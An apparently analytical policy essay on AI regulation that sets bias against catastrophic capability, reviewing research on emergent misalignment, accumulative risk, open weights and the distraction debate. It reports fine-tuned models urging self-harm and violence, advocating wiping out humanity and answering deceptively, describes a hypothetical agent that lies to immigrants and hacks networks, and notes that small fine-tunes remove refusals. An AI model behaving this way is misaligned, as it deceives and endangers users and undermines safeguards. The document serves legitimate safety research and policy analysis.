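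The conflict between fairness measures is a bigger problem for this view. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value, so even a tool that pursued exactly the goal its developer intended would be unfair by one of those standards. Choosing the standard is part of social alignment, but a legislature or court still has to make that choice, however well the developer trains the tool.

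Treating all bias as a goal problem could also make it harder for victims to sue. A disparate impact claim needs no proof of intent, but if courts started asking what goal the software was pursuing, a rejected applicant would need evidence from experiments that only the developer could run.

### How goals, capabilities and bias combine

A bad goal does little harm if the system can't act on it, and a dangerous capability does none until a person or a system uses it. Suppose customers use an agent a million times a year. It tries to break into another company's network once in every 1,000 uses, and 1% of its attempts succeed, which makes ten break-ins a year. If a new version tries just as often but succeeds half the time, it will break in 500 times a year. To get back to ten by improving the agent's behaviour alone, its developer would have to cut the attempts by 98%, to one in every 50,000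 uses.

The rate of bad behaviour a regulator can tolerate therefore depends on what the system can do. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but was also better at hacking, and neither fact alone shows whether the overall risk rose or fell. Multiplying the two rates may understate the risk, because a more capable agent may be better at hiding its attempts and criminals prefer more effective tools.

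Bias needs no unusual ability, but a bad goal can produce it. Suppose the recruiting agent learns that recent immigrants seldom complain when a job turns out worse than promised, and so tells most of its lies to them. An auditor who compared groups would find the disparity, but the company could remove it by having the agent lie to everyone equally. This would satisfy the auditor and leave more people deceived. A rule against deceiving applicants would address both the lying and the disparity, and comparing groups would still provide useful evidence that the agent was lying.

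### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly makes it behave badly elsewhere, provide some of the most direct evidence that the concerns overlap. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model told people to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

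*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model also picked up an apparent intention to harm the user.

Later experiments found the effect in many models, though not with every kind of training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data, measured with 168 questions on other subjects.

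Training on insecure code has a less reliable effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original result on GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four large models, including GPT-4o, and found that training on insecure code made all four less aligned.

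Low misalignment rates are hard to interpret. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different AI judges and different treatments of borderline scores, the misalignment rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless data expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were then misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data may therefore not be due to the harm in the data, but a rise from zero to 40% is much too large to explain this way.

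For regulation, it matters whether discrimination, deception and dangerous answers increase together. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. Their score measures how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model used up. If a model discriminated in 10% of its answers before training and 55% afterwards, it would score 0.5, because it lost half of the 90% that it had been getting right. These are the averages over the 13 datasets (the number at the end of each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights):

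| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
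| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three behaviours got much worse in the worst-affected model. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly any more discriminatory, so it would have passed a bias test. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because its unusual design meant that this training method left much of the model unaltered.

The results also differed between datasets. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most researchers use, but their average discrimination score was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same result on those eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

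Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used AI judges for scoring. The deception scores are also harder to interpret because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the deception questions before training, which left them little room to get worse.

This training did not make the models more capable. On tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, six models' scores changed by less than two percentage points and the other two fell by about six or seven. Those tests did not cover hacking or laboratory work, and the score for dangerous content counts harmful answers without checking whether they would work. The experiments show that bias and deception can have a common cause in training, but they give no reason to think that the same training creates dangerous capabilities.

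It is also doubtful that these models acquired a new goal, although some researchers say they took on an evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models gave worse answers after training to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The average correlation between distance and how evil the answer was came to −0.73. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. This looks more like bad behavior spreading to similar situations than an aim that the model pursues everywhere.

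Realignment is just as sensitive to the form of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, and that further training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Companies commonly fine-tune a general-purpose model to adapt it to their own work. A recruiting company that trains its agent on misleading job adverts might expect it to write some misleading adverts, but the agent could also discriminate. The company should therefore test the adapted model for faults other than the one it expects, though the American frontier laws will rarely require this.

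### Small harms that add up

Bias usually causes limited losses for many people, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether that makes it less urgent than a capability that could cause a disaster. She distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or permanent ruin. A *decisive* risk is a sudden catastrophe caused by a very advanced system. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller harms that gradually weaken economic and political institutions, until some further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argued that the harms of existing AI systems can also worsen other threats to humanity.

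Suppose a country would almost certainly cope with a severe epidemic if its people trusted their hospitals and officials. Twenty separate AI problems, among them biased benefit decisions, deceptive agents and cyberattacks on clinics, each reduce its chance of coping by 3%. Together they lower it to 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A regulator who judged each problem on its own would give all twenty low priority.

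These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on whether the harms last. If the country repaired fifteen of the twenty before the epidemic, its chance of coping would be about 86%. The argument therefore gives a good reason to correct biased systems quickly, even when each victim loses little.

The idea that social problems could contribute to a future collapse doesn't help much in deciding which harm to correct first, because almost any social problem could. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, extends the idea and argues that discrimination can arise from the interaction of models, data practices and business incentives, none of which is harmful alone. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data. A regulator would still have to compare results between groups to find out whether discrimination had occurred.

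Even if Kasirzadeh is right that these harms can contribute to the same collapse, each still needs its own form of prevention. Comparing selection rates can reveal a biased hiring tool, but testing a model's ability to break into networks cannot. Her argument does expose a weakness in the American frontier laws, which define catastrophe by the damage from a single incident. If criminals used one model for a thousand cyberattacks that cost $2 million each, they would do $2 billion of damage without any attack coming near the $1 billion threshold. Legislators could fix this by making the laws count the combined damage from related incidents over a year.

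### When one remedy gets in the way of another

Publishing a model's weights helps people who study bias. The correction that worked best in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests required access to the model's internal workings. Much of the research on emergent misalignment also uses open models, which outsiders can retrain without the developer's permission and the developer can't alter during a study.

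The same freedom to retrain a model lets criminals remove its safeguards. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which small amounts of extra training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

This conflict hardly affects task-specific systems such as CV-scoring programs, which are of little use to an attacker. To check a general-purpose model for hiring bias, an auditor needs to run many applications through it using the employer's own prompt, and may need to examine its internal workings. The developer can allow both on its own computers without handing over a copy. But a developer could shut out its critics, so a regulator should decide who qualifies for access. Publishing the weights is still better for models that skilled testers have tried hard, and failed, to make dangerous.

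Publishing test results raises the same difficulty. Victims of a biased hiring tool benefit if its selection rates are public, but a full account of how a model broke into a well-defended network would help other intruders. Regulators need the full results in both cases. The public account of the break-in has to omit some details, which makes it easier for a company to hide a failure that outsiders should know about.

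### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from bias

Some critics think the concerns compete for attention and that bias gets too little of it. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into two steps, either of which could fail. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and this would have to draw effort away from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction.

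*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the study that best tests the charge on ordinary people. Its three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different effects of AI.

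The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was inconsistent. The P values here are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to use the measure | Third experiment |
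|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction. It just missed statistical significance, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

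But the critics mostly worry about institutions, and the experiments can't show what happens to budgets and laws. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

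Two official bodies have turned away from bias. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after wide consultation, they narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is especially useful. They want it to complement others' work on broader concerns, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

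This division of labour is reasonable because few organisations can test whether a model can take over a network, while courts, statisticians and equality regulators have dealt with discrimination for decades. But it works only if the bodies that deal with discrimination have the money, staff and access to models they now need. A government that cuts its equality regulator while funding its security institute can't justify the cut by citing this division of labour.

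Other institutions continued to address AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of public argument about extinction, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. A few days later, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms.

American state laws are harder to interpret. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination in the same period that New York and Illinois followed California in regulating frontier models. The timing fits the critics' account, but opponents of the Colorado law complained about its cost, vagueness and treatment of race, and none of those complaints depends on a fear of catastrophe.

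Opponents of regulation also use the same argument against rules on dangerous capabilities and rules on bias. Casper and colleagues quote members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Helberg likewise dismissed action on discrimination for lack of evidence. People who want either kind of rule therefore share an interest in duties that would produce the missing evidence.

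A fairer test of whether catastrophic risk distracts from other concerns would count the staff, grants and hearings devoted to each concern over several years, and trace where the resources for catastrophic risk came from. The critics are right about a regulator that moves staff from its discrimination unit to capability testing, but a regulator that hires new testers out of a larger budget has taken nothing from its work on bias.
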